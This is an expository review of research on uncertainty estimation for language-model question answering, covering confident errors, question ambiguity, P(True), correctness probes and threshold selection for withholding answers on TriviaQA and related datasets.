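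To establish which questions a model could reliably answer, the study asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5, using a prompt with three worked examples. It kept the questions for which the model's answers consistently matched the reference exactly.

Simhi and colleagues then asked the same questions with a different introduction and one worked example. In one version, someone with a big school project asks for help with the tricky parts. The other version contains deliberate spelling mistakes and describes two students preparing for a hard test. Alice, the smarter student, asks the questions, and Bob, who only needs to pass, tries his best. On TriviaQA, the models now gave wrong greedy answers to 2 to 9 percent of the known questions. These figures exclude the 10 to 45 percent of apparent errors that the researchers discarded as possible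 grading mistakes.

The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with the school-project prompt, about 20 percent of the errors had a first-token probability above the threshold of 0.5. That is roughly 140 of 19,600 answers, or 0.7 percent of the known questions.

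Any score with an AUROC below 1 leaves some errors on the wrong side of a threshold, so the 10 to 40 percent could reflect ordinary overlap between the scores of correct and wrong answers. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the two introductions produced confident errors on the same questions. They divided the number of questions in both sets by the number in either. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the result was 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for randomly chosen errors. But the model's least certain errors also recurred, at 23 percent. The gap was wider for the instruction-tuned Mistral, with 36 percent for the most certain errors and 14 percent for the least certain. Confident errors therefore recur, but for the base models, which are not trained to chat, much of that recurrence is common to errors in general.

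Some of the confident errors may not be errors. The paper gives six examples, all from Natural Questions, and in at least two the model's answer is defensible. For a question about the measure of the number of different species in an area, the reference answer is "biodiversity", but Gemma answered "species richness", which is the standard term. For a question about who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, the reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but the model answered Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake. Six examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that when a question is ambiguous, an exact-match grader can count a defensible answer as a confident error.

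The choice of certainty measure matters too. Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors tended to have shorter first tokens than uncertain errors, but they did not explain why. One possible reason is that a short token can begin several names.

### The effect of instruction tuning and model size

Simhi and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes the problem worse. About 20 percent of the base Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, whereas about 20 percent of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. The tuned model was more confident in its errors, but those errors may not be harder to detect. If the probabilities of correct answers also rose, the ranking of answers by probability may not have changed, and neither may the AUROC.

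A later paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), allows a fairer comparison because it sets a separate threshold for each model. It reports these shares of Mistral's errors above the threshold, for questions the model had shown it could answer.

| Certainty measure and dataset | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability, TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| First-token probability, Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
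| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Semantic entropy, Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

With semantic entropy, the share rose on both datasets, which fits the earlier observation that instruction-tuned models vary their answers less. With first-token probability, it rose slightly on TriviaQA and fell considerably on Natural Questions. Instruction tuning therefore seems to hurt scores based on repeated samples more consistently than token probabilities, at least for Mistral. Larger models still had the problem in both papers. Gemma-2-27B's errors had about the same confidence as those of the 9-billion-parameter version.

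### What the altered prompts limit

The introductions in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* are unusual ways to ask a trivia question, and one of them suggests that a mediocre performance is good enough. *HACK* addresses this with more neutral prompts. One kind tells the model to be accurate, and another resembles ordinary requests for help. Human annotators rated the prompts resembling ordinary requests as more neutral than prompts designed to manipulate a model. The errors still occurred. When told to be truthful, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. On TriviaQA, the four kinds of prompt produced errors on 3.7 to 6.4 percent of the known questions.

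*HACK* sorts errors by whether the model knows the answer and whether it is certain, which gives four types.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the correct answer | certainty misalignment | hesitation |
| Does not know it | uninformed guess | informed hedging |

As a check on the knowledge test, the researchers tried to correct errors by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it writes. Steering can't supply a fact that the model never stored. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21 percent of errors on known questions and 5 to 7 percent of the other errors. The two groups seem to differ, though steering left most errors in both uncorrected.

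In the same paper, errors on questions the model knows are a small share of ordinary trivia errors. In six attempts at each TriviaQA question, the three base models were right every time on 65 to 67 percent of questions and never right on 29 to 32 percent, with very few in between. Mistral got 7,650 questions wrong on all six attempts. The ordinary-request prompts added about 765 errors on questions it had always answered correctly, or one for every ten it had always gotten wrong. The ratios for Llama and Gemma are similar.

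Most errors in an ordinary TriviaQA test therefore belong in the bottom row of the table. *HACK*'s main analysis of certainty covers only the top row, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary errors a model makes confidently. Part of the effect may also come from the number of worked examples, which dropped from three in the knowledge test to one in the altered prompts. A test that kept three examples throughout would isolate the effect of the new introduction.

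### Questions with more than one acceptable answer

A correct answer can look uncertain because the question is ambiguous. The most common type of rock in the Earth's crust could be granite, if the question means the continents, or mafic rock, if it means the ocean floor. An accurate model might give each answer half the time. Its semantic entropy would be 0.69 nats, the same as that of a model that splits its answers evenly between one right answer and one wrong one.

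Ambiguity can make an uncertainty score look better or worse, depending on the reference answers. If they include both kinds of rock, both answers count as correct despite their high uncertainty, which lowers the AUROC. If they include only granite, the grader marks about half of this model's answers wrong, and the score appears to have predicted errors when the reference list was missing a correct answer.

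Tomov and colleagues argue in *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2025) that current uncertainty scores work well only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself rather than from a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). They introduced two question-answering datasets in which the true probability of each answer is known, and found that the scores performed close to random on ambiguous questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) summarises their theoretical result that scores based on agreement between samples or between several models are guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only if aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

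A question with two candidate answers illustrates why.

| Model's probabilities | True probabilities | Entropy in nats | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 0.69 | none |
| 50% and 50% | 100% and 0% | 0.69 | half the probability is on a wrong answer |
| 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% | 0 | one acceptable answer is missing |

The models in the first two rows have the same entropy, but only one of them lacks knowledge. The model in the third row also lacks some knowledge, yet its entropy is zero. If every question had a single true answer, a model could only be confidently correct, confidently wrong, or uncertain as in the second row, and high entropy would always mean that the model had put some probability on a wrong answer.

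This result does not carry over directly to TriviaQA. The theorem concerns the match between the model's probabilities and the true ones, while a trivia test only checks whether one answer is acceptable. The model in the third row would be marked correct, and its low uncertainty would raise the AUROC. Scores can therefore perform near chance as measures of epistemic uncertainty and still predict errors on trivia questions.

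### Measuring the effect of ambiguity on TriviaQA

Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared error prediction on ambiguous and unambiguous questions, using TriviaQA and AmbigQA. For AmbigQA, human annotators took questions that people had typed into Google and listed the different readings and their answers. Five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each, gave one greedy answer and ten samples at temperature 1.0 per question. Three of the models had extra training to give varied answers or to handle ambiguity. The results below use correctness labels from AlignScore, the consistency model that did well in Santilli and colleagues' comparison with human labels.

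The researchers computed six uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, semantic energy and a score based on the probability of the most likely sampled answer. For three of the models, they calculated the AUROC of all six scores combined before adding any information about ambiguity.

| Model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, unambiguous | TriviaQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, unambiguous | AmbigQA, ambiguous |
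|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.876 | 0.846 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.855 | 0.825 | 0.719 |
| A²Search-7B | 0.845 | 0.855 | 0.832 | 0.826 | 0.732 |

Ambiguity lowered the AUROC by about 0.1 on AmbigQA, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 on TriviaQA. The combined scores still performed much better than chance on the ambiguous AmbigQA questions.

These AUROCs are high partly because every predictor in the study is trained, including the baseline. Each predictor is a small neural network that learns from labelled questions to predict errors from one or more uncertainty scores. The researchers tried up to 15 settings for each network, then chose the best setting and reported its result on the same validation questions. They acknowledge that this may make the results optimistic. The combined AUROCs, which range from 0.845 to 0.895 across the five models, are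 therefore not comparable with the AUROC of an untrained score.

The results for single scores are easier to compare. A network with one input ranks the answers in the same order as the raw score, and so has the same AUROC, unless it learns that the risk of error sometimes falls as the score rises. Semantic entropy alone reached 0.814 for Qwen3-14B and 0.868 for Llama-3.1-8B. These values are at or slightly above the top of the range from other studies, and they don't suggest that ambiguity ruins semantic entropy on TriviaQA. Semantic energy did better than semantic entropy on Qwen3-14B, at 0.846, but the two were nearly equal, at 0.857 and 0.860, for a version of Llama trained to give varied answers. This would be expected if semantic energy helps mainly by breaking ties, since a model with more varied answers has fewer ties.

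The labels for ambiguity on TriviaQA are less reliable than those on AmbigQA, because a Qwen model produced them. The reported share of ambiguous TriviaQA questions is about 16 percent, but the models' accuracies imply a share of about 48 percent in the experiment. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 85.7 percent on unambiguous questions, 79.9 percent on ambiguous ones and 82.9 percent overall, which is almost exactly halfway between the two. If the Qwen model labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, the true effect of ambiguity on TriviaQA is larger than the measured 0.01 to 0.02.

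### Whether knowing about ambiguity helps

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tried to improve error prediction by giving the predictor information about which questions were ambiguous. One design trains separate networks for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, and another adds a penalty for ambiguity to the predicted risk. Each design has two versions, one using the ambiguity labels and the other using a classifier's estimate of the probability that a question is ambiguous.

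In one example, a question about the number of levels in *Pac-Man* has two defensible answers: 256 in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based on semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 73.8 percent chance of being wrong. Adding an estimate of ambiguity lowered that chance to zero. For a question about the number of lines in a sonnet, which has one answer, the predicted chance of error was 1.2 percent.

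Across TriviaQA, adding the classifier's estimate of ambiguity raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen3-14B from 0.814 to 0.847 with separate networks. Adding the actual ambiguity labels raised it only to 0.820. This is odd if ambiguity is what matters, especially as the classifier recognises ambiguous TriviaQA questions poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.62. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the classifier's output may contain information about errors that has little to do with ambiguity.

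A score called mutual information supports the second explanation. To compute it, the experimenter asks the question repeatedly, shows the model its earlier answers and measures how much they influence the later ones. Earlier answers should have little influence on a model that knows several acceptable answers, so the score is meant to be unaffected by ambiguity. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, it barely predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.542. Adding the true ambiguity labels raised the AUROC to 0.588, while adding the classifier's estimates raised it to 0.737. A weak guess about ambiguity can hardly explain such a large gain. The study's improvements show that extra features help predict errors, but they are poor evidence of how many trivia errors go undetected because of ambiguity.

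### Weighing the causes on ordinary trivia questions

Both kinds of failure occur on unaltered TriviaQA questions, but they can lower an AUROC by different amounts. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.85 on questions with one acceptable answer, and a share $x$ of the correct answers comes from ambiguous questions, where the score does not separate correct answers from errors at all. The AUROC for those answers is 0.5, so the overall AUROC is $0.85 - 0.35x$. If $x$ is 16 percent, the AUROC falls to 0.79. For it to fall to 0.60, $x$ would have to be 71 percent. In Staliūnaitė and colleagues' results, the scores worked almost as well on the TriviaQA questions labelled ambiguous as on the rest. Ambiguity probably lowers the AUROC by a few hundredths on this dataset and by considerably more on questions like those in AmbigQA.

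Semantic entropy cannot distinguish a unanimous error, where every sample gives the same wrong answer, from a unanimous correct answer. If about 40 percent of errors are unanimous, as Ma and colleagues' figures suggest, its AUROC cannot get far beyond 0.75 to 0.80, where many published results lie. A result near chance requires far more unanimous errors. If 90 percent of correct answers have zero entropy, 82 percent of errors must be unanimous to limit the AUROC to 0.55. Grünefeld and colleagues' explanation, confidently remembered false facts, would have to account for about nine in ten errors to hold the AUROC at 0.51, well above the limits of 61 percent for Qwen3-8B and 50 percent for ERNIE. A low sampling temperature could make that many errors unanimous without changing what the model knows.

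Simhi and colleagues found real errors, but they did so by changing the prompt after a model had answered correctly. These errors matter more for a chatbot, whose users phrase questions in many ways, than for a test that asks every question in one fixed format.

To find out which cause dominates, an experimenter can take fifty wrong answers on which all samples agreed and check whether each is right under another reading of the question. The next step is to draw twenty more samples per question at a higher temperature, since any alternative that now appears was hidden only by the sampling settings. Finally, the experimenter can ask each question again with a different neutral introduction and the same worked examples. If the correct answer appears, the model had stored the fact but failed to use it. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it has probably learned something false,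 and drawing more samples will not expose the error.

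## Using probes and self-assessment to decide when to withhold an answer

Semantic entropy gives every unanimous answer the same score, so a user who trusts unanimous answers will accept some confident errors. P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, can still differ between these answers. So can the score from a correctness probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal activations. Both scores are useful for selective prediction, in which a system answers only when the uncertainty score is below a threshold.

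### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True) at the AI company Anthropic. It takes three steps.

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. A second prompt repeats the question, adds the proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False.
3. The experimenter reads the probability of "(A)". One minus this probability is the uncertainty score.

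The second prompt takes one short extra pass through the model and needs no labeled answers. Because there are only two options, the model can't spread its probability over different wordings of a name. In another version, the prompt first lists five answers that the model sampled at temperature 1, then asks about one of them. This version worked significantly better on the short-answer tasks, which included TriviaQA, but the model had to sample four more answers per question.

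Without graded examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. Adding them mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC. The examples therefore matter more for withholding every answer with a P(True) below 50 percent than for just ranking answers.

Later comparisons disagree about how well P(True) works on TriviaQA. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy did much better than P(True), and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.787 for semantic entropy and 0.670 for P(True). Grünefeld and colleagues found that P(True) did better than semantic entropy, with a score of 0.69. Differences in the prompt may explain some of the disagreement. For example, the prompt in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) includes several graded examples, each with its own set of sampled answers, so that version of P(True)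 needs both labels and sampling.

Asking a model for a verdict in words is less informative than reading a probability. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) had two older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, judge answers by replying "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure". On several datasets, withholding Gemini's answers based on these verdicts barely improved accuracy. This may be partly because a score with only three values produces many ties. Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer models or other prompts might do better.

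### Training a correctness probe

A correctness probe needs labelled answers and access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with most commercial models. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained one for *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*.

1. The model answered 700 questions, and a judge model labelled the answers.
2. For each question, the researchers saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In the formula below, $h$ is this list of numbers.
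3. A logistic regression learned one weight for each number, so that

$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

4. For a new question, the probe applies the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to the new hidden state. One minus the result is the uncertainty score.

The probe adds almost no computation, because the model calculates the hidden states anyway. It uses the hidden state at the last prompt token, so a system can decide to withhold an answer before the model generates one. But this probe only predicts whether the model will get the question right, so two answers to the same question receive the same score. A probe on the last token of the answer can give them different scores.

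Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained a similar predictor, called P(IK) for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained the predictor on the share that were correct. This method retrained the whole model, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. The 52-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.864 at predicting whether more than half of the sampled answers to new TriviaQA questions would be correct.

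Kossen and colleagues instead trained probes to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high. These semantic entropy probes need no correctness labels, but the experimenter has to sample ten answers to each training question.

| Score | Extra work per new question | Labelled answers | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | one short pass | none | token probabilities |
| P(True) with samples | several answers and one pass | none, or a few for the prompt | token probabilities |
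| Correctness probe | almost none | hundreds or thousands | activations |
| Semantic entropy probe | almost none | none | activations |
| Semantic entropy, counting | about ten answers and grouping | none | text only |

### What a successful probe reveals

If a probe separates correct from wrong answers that all have zero semantic entropy, the model contains information about its errors that its output probabilities do not show. Phillips and colleagues plotted semantic entropy and probe scores for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA. Many questions had zero semantic entropy, including some that the model answered wrongly. Probe scores for these questions varied widely, and the probe often rated the wrong answers as riskier. The paper gives no AUROC for these questions alone, so the size of the effect is unclear.

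A probe can predict a model's errors without any information about the correct answers. If a model gets most questions about 1980s pop charts wrong, for example, a probe can predict many errors just by detecting the topic. Kadavath and colleagues were similarly concerned that P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, might measure how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models of about equal ability with different training data, and found that each predicted its own knowledge somewhat better than the other's. P(IK) therefore seems to depend partly on what the particular model knows.

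Another way to test this is to compare a probe with a classifier that uses only the text. *HIVE* (2026) does this for a diffusion language model, which refines a whole answer repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. On TriviaQA, adding internal activations raised the AUROC by 0.038 over a classifier given only the question and answer.

Probes may also outperform output-based scores only on certain questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. For four models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy scored between 0.44 and 0.64. On three datasets of more ordinary questions, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, about the same as a classifier using the model's activations. However, the researchers supplied the correct and incorrect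 answers and did not test TriviaQA, so these results may not hold for answers that a model writes itself.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. A threshold keeps 80 percent of the correct answers and 25 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Answers kept | 560 | 75 | 635 | 12% |
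| Answers withheld | 140 | 225 | 365 | 62% |

The system avoids 225 errors but also withholds 140 correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is compared with how useful a correct answer is. If the score ranked answers at random, the error rate would stay at about 30 percent however many answers the system withheld.

Bouchard and Chauhan raised Gemini's accuracy on NQ-Open from 28 to 63 percent by keeping only answers with a confidence of at least 0.6 on their best sampling-based score. This is a large improvement, but 37 percent of the remaining answers were still wrong. To judge the improvement, a user would also need to know how many questions the system left unanswered.

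A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose five answers, ordered from least to most uncertain, are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The second row of risks below is for an ideal uncertainty score, which ranks both wrong answers last.

| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
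|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| Risk with ideal ranking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% |

The area under the curve is roughly the average risk across coverage levels, which is 0.197 here and 0.130 for the ideal ranking. The difference, 0.067, is the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, or E-AURC. A lower E-AURC is better, and zero means the score ranks every wrong answer after every correct one.

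Unlike AUROC, the excess area depends on the model's error rate $r$. For a large set of answers in random order, it is about $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, which is 0.25 when 30 percent are wrong but only 0.05 when 5 percent are wrong. A more accurate model can therefore have a smaller excess area without having a better uncertainty score.

To choose a threshold for a target error rate, Phillips and colleagues use a separate batch of labelled answers, called a calibration set. They pick the highest threshold at which the error rate among the kept answers is no more than the target, then apply it to new questions. The target calibration error, or TCE, measures how far the result misses:

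$$\text{TCE} = \text{average over } \alpha \text{ of } |R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)-\alpha|$$

where $\alpha$ is the target and $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ is the error rate on the new questions. Phillips and colleagues average over targets from 5 to 30 percent. A TCE of 0.05 means that the actual error rate differs from the target by 5 percentage points on average. The measure treats an error rate below the target as just as bad as one above it, although only the higher one is unsafe.

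A strict error-rate target needs a large calibration set. If a threshold keeps 60 answers and 3 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent. Choosing the highest threshold that meets the target also favours thresholds that did well on the calibration set by chance.

### The error floor

Ties can make a low error rate impossible even with a large calibration set. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 answers share the lowest uncertainty score and 90 of them are wrong. A threshold must keep all 600 or none, so the strictest threshold that keeps any answers has an error rate of 15 percent. Raising it adds answers that are usually wrong more often, so no threshold gets below 15 percent. The system can meet a 5 percent target only by withholding every answer.

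AUROC can hide this problem. The AUROC in this example could be as high as 0.81 (by the formula for ties in the previous section), which compares well with most published results.

A second score can lower the minimum error rate by separating the tied answers. If a probe keeps 80 percent of the 510 correct answers in the tied group and half of the 90 wrong ones, 453 answers remain, and about 10 percent of them are wrong. The probe doesn't need to work well on the other 400 questions, because the system withholds those answers anyway.

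### Semantic entropy and probes on four models

Phillips and colleagues tested whether adding a probe helps in practice. They used TriviaQA and two medical datasets: BioASQ, whose questions are based on research abstracts, and MedicalQA, which turns multiple-choice exam questions into open ones. On each dataset, four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answered the same 1,000 questions. The judge model graded an answer sampled at temperature 0.1, and the researchers computed semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 1. They used 70 percent of the questions for training, 15 percent for calibration and 15 percent for testing. A second logistic regression combined the probe's score with semantic entropy.

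The table gives the TriviaQA results. The figures after accuracy are AUROCs, except the correlation, which is the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the probe's score.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean negative log-likelihood | Semantic entropy | Probe | Correlation | Entropy and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.51 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.3% | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.54 | 0.910 |
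| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 71.5% | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.796 |

The Llama result matters because published studies conflict. Grünefeld and colleagues measured a semantic entropy AUROC of 0.51 on a model of the same family and size, though they did not say whether it was the instruction-tuned version used here. The test set had only about 150 questions, but the bootstrap standard deviation of 0.027 is far too small to explain the gap between the two results. Semantic entropy therefore does not always perform near chance on TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B.

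Gemma's mean negative log-likelihood, however, predicted errors no better than chance. The labels can't be the cause, because semantic entropy reached 0.752 with the same labels. One possible cause is that the answers' wording dilutes the average, but the paper does not test this.

Semantic entropy did better than the probe for Llama and Ministral but worse for Qwen. The standard deviations were 0.025 to 0.045, so the order could change on another sample of questions. The moderate correlations between the two scores suggest that they contain partly different information, which is the reason for combining them. However, the combination beat semantic entropy only for Qwen and Gemma.

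The paper's detailed results are similarly mixed when averaged over the four models. In each cell below, the first number is for semantic entropy alone and the second is for the combination.

| Dataset | AUROC | Excess area | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.09, 0.08 | 0.08, 0.05 |
| BioASQ | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.11, 0.16 |
| MedicalQA | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.22 | 0.41, 0.49 |

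In the averages Phillips and colleagues report, the combination improves on semantic entropy's AUROC only on TriviaQA, although they write that it consistently improves AUROC over the entropy-based scores on all three datasets. The lower average TCE on TriviaQA comes mostly from Gemma, whose TCE fell from 0.215 to 0.057. Qwen's TCE rose from 0.045 to 0.077, although its AUROC also rose, to 0.910. In this small test, a better ranking did not make Qwen's thresholds more reliable.

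Training the probe and the second regression on the same questions may have weakened the combination. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the probe look better than it is. The regression may therefore rely too heavily on the probe. Ministral's results on MedicalQA fit this explanation, since semantic entropy alone scored 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combination 0.628. Training the second regression on questions the probe has not seen would avoid the problem.

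Combining the correctness probe with a semantic entropy probe has a clearer practical advantage. On TriviaQA, this pair averaged 0.82, almost the same as semantic entropy, without extra samples for a new question. The paper claims that its gains require only a single pass through the model. That is true of this pair, but not of the combination with semantic entropy itself, which needs ten samples.

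The paper's example of an error floor is Ministral on BioASQ, where the model answered 50.3 percent of questions correctly. With the entropy-based scores, the error rate did not fall below 15 percent unless the system withheld nearly every answer. Thresholds chosen for stricter targets therefore produced error rates well above them. Adding the probe lowered the floor and brought the error rates closer to the targets.

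For semantic entropy in this example, adding the probe reduced the excess area from 0.132 to 0.114 and TCE from 0.071 to 0.061, while AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.791. This supports the argument that AUROC can fail to reflect changes among the most trusted answers. But all three changes are smaller than the bootstrap standard deviations. If a system answers a fifth of 150 test questions, an error rate of 15 percent means only four or five wrong answers, so confirming the improvement would require a larger test.

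Phillips and colleagues list further limitations. They tested only short answers and small models, and their probe needs labelled data. They also compute TCE from the model's overall error rate when a threshold withholds every answer, which penalises complete refusal less than some other rules would. This choice affects results most on MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17 to 23 percent of questions correctly and often had no usable threshold.

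### Using a threshold on different questions

A threshold can fail on new questions even if the score separates correct answers from wrong ones as well as before. The threshold in the first example keeps 80 percent of correct answers and 25 percent of wrong ones. If the new questions are harder and the model gets 600 of 1,000 wrong, the system keeps 320 correct answers and 150 wrong ones. The error rate among the kept answers rises from 12 to 32 percent.

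The distribution of the scores can change as well. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested this for 19 uncertainty scores in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They used 500 calibration questions to choose thresholds that would catch a target share of wrong answers (the recall). They then measured the actual recall on 1,000 TriviaQA questions and averaged its absolute difference from the target over all targets from 0 to 1. The table gives this average recall error for Llama-3-8B by the source of the calibration questions, which include GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

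| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Correctness probe | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

When thresholds were calibrated on mathematics problems, P(True) missed the target recall by about 26 percentage points on average, and semantic entropy by about 7. For GPT-4o-mini, P(True) still missed by 12 points when thresholds were calibrated on TriviaQA questions, and semantic entropy missed by 6.

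A score can have a low recall error without being useful. Random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a low recall error, because a threshold that flags 80 percent of wrong answers on one dataset would flag about 80 percent on any other, along with 80 percent of the correct answers. Recall error should therefore be reported with AUROC or a risk-coverage curve.

Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts. Adding earlier chat messages or typing errors hardly affected how well most scores ranked answers. Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation worsened the rankings more, especially for scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Scores based on agreement between samples were less affected. These tests measured only ranking, so they don't show whether a threshold chosen with one prompt would still meet its target with another. Averaging several scores improved the results,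 even with very little labelled data.

### Using a probe on different questions or models

A probe can also lose its ability to rank answers when the questions change. Kossen and colleagues used four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open), training probes on some and testing them on another. On familiar kinds of question, correctness probes and semantic entropy probes had average AUROCs within 0.03 of each other. On unfamiliar kinds, correctness probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 lower than semantic entropy probes, depending on the model, and neither matched the scores based on repeated samples.

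Kossen and colleagues suggest that correctness probes learn features of a particular dataset, such as which topics the model does badly on. Semantic entropy may also be easier to predict from activations because it describes the model's own behaviour, while correctness labels come from outside the model and contain mistakes. Semantic entropy probes can also rely on dataset features. BioASQ has many yes-no questions, which usually have low entropy, so a probe can predict entropy well there by recognising the question type.

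P(IK) transferred unevenly to other tasks. After training only on TriviaQA, the 52-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.624 on GSM8K and 0.606 on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage. Its scores on LAMBADA were uniformly low, so using a threshold chosen on trivia could have meant withholding nearly every answer. Training on three more tasks, including LAMBADA, raised the AUROC to 0.853 on LAMBADA and to 0.752 on GSM8K, which was still not part of the training.

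Cho and colleagues likewise found that training on several datasets helps. Their probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets and testing on another raised these averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models, but hardly helped the older GPT-2 models. On a fourth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so a system using them would have tended to withhold the correct answers.

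Training on more varied data does not always help a probe transfer to new questions. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that neither its new probe nor an ordinary one transferred reliably when trained on two datasets and tested on a third. The only clearly meaningful result came when TriviaQA was the test set. *HIVE* is more encouraging, since its classifier trained on TriviaQA still beat the text-only version by 0.03 to 0.05 AUROC on two other question sets.

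Moving a probe to another model is even harder. In Cho and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on the smallest GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.59 on the next larger version, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on that version. A probe trained on the larger version had an AUROC of 0.50 on the smallest, and transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave 0.44 to 0.48. Replacing the model behind a system will therefore probably require labeling new answers, retraining the probe and choosing a new threshold.
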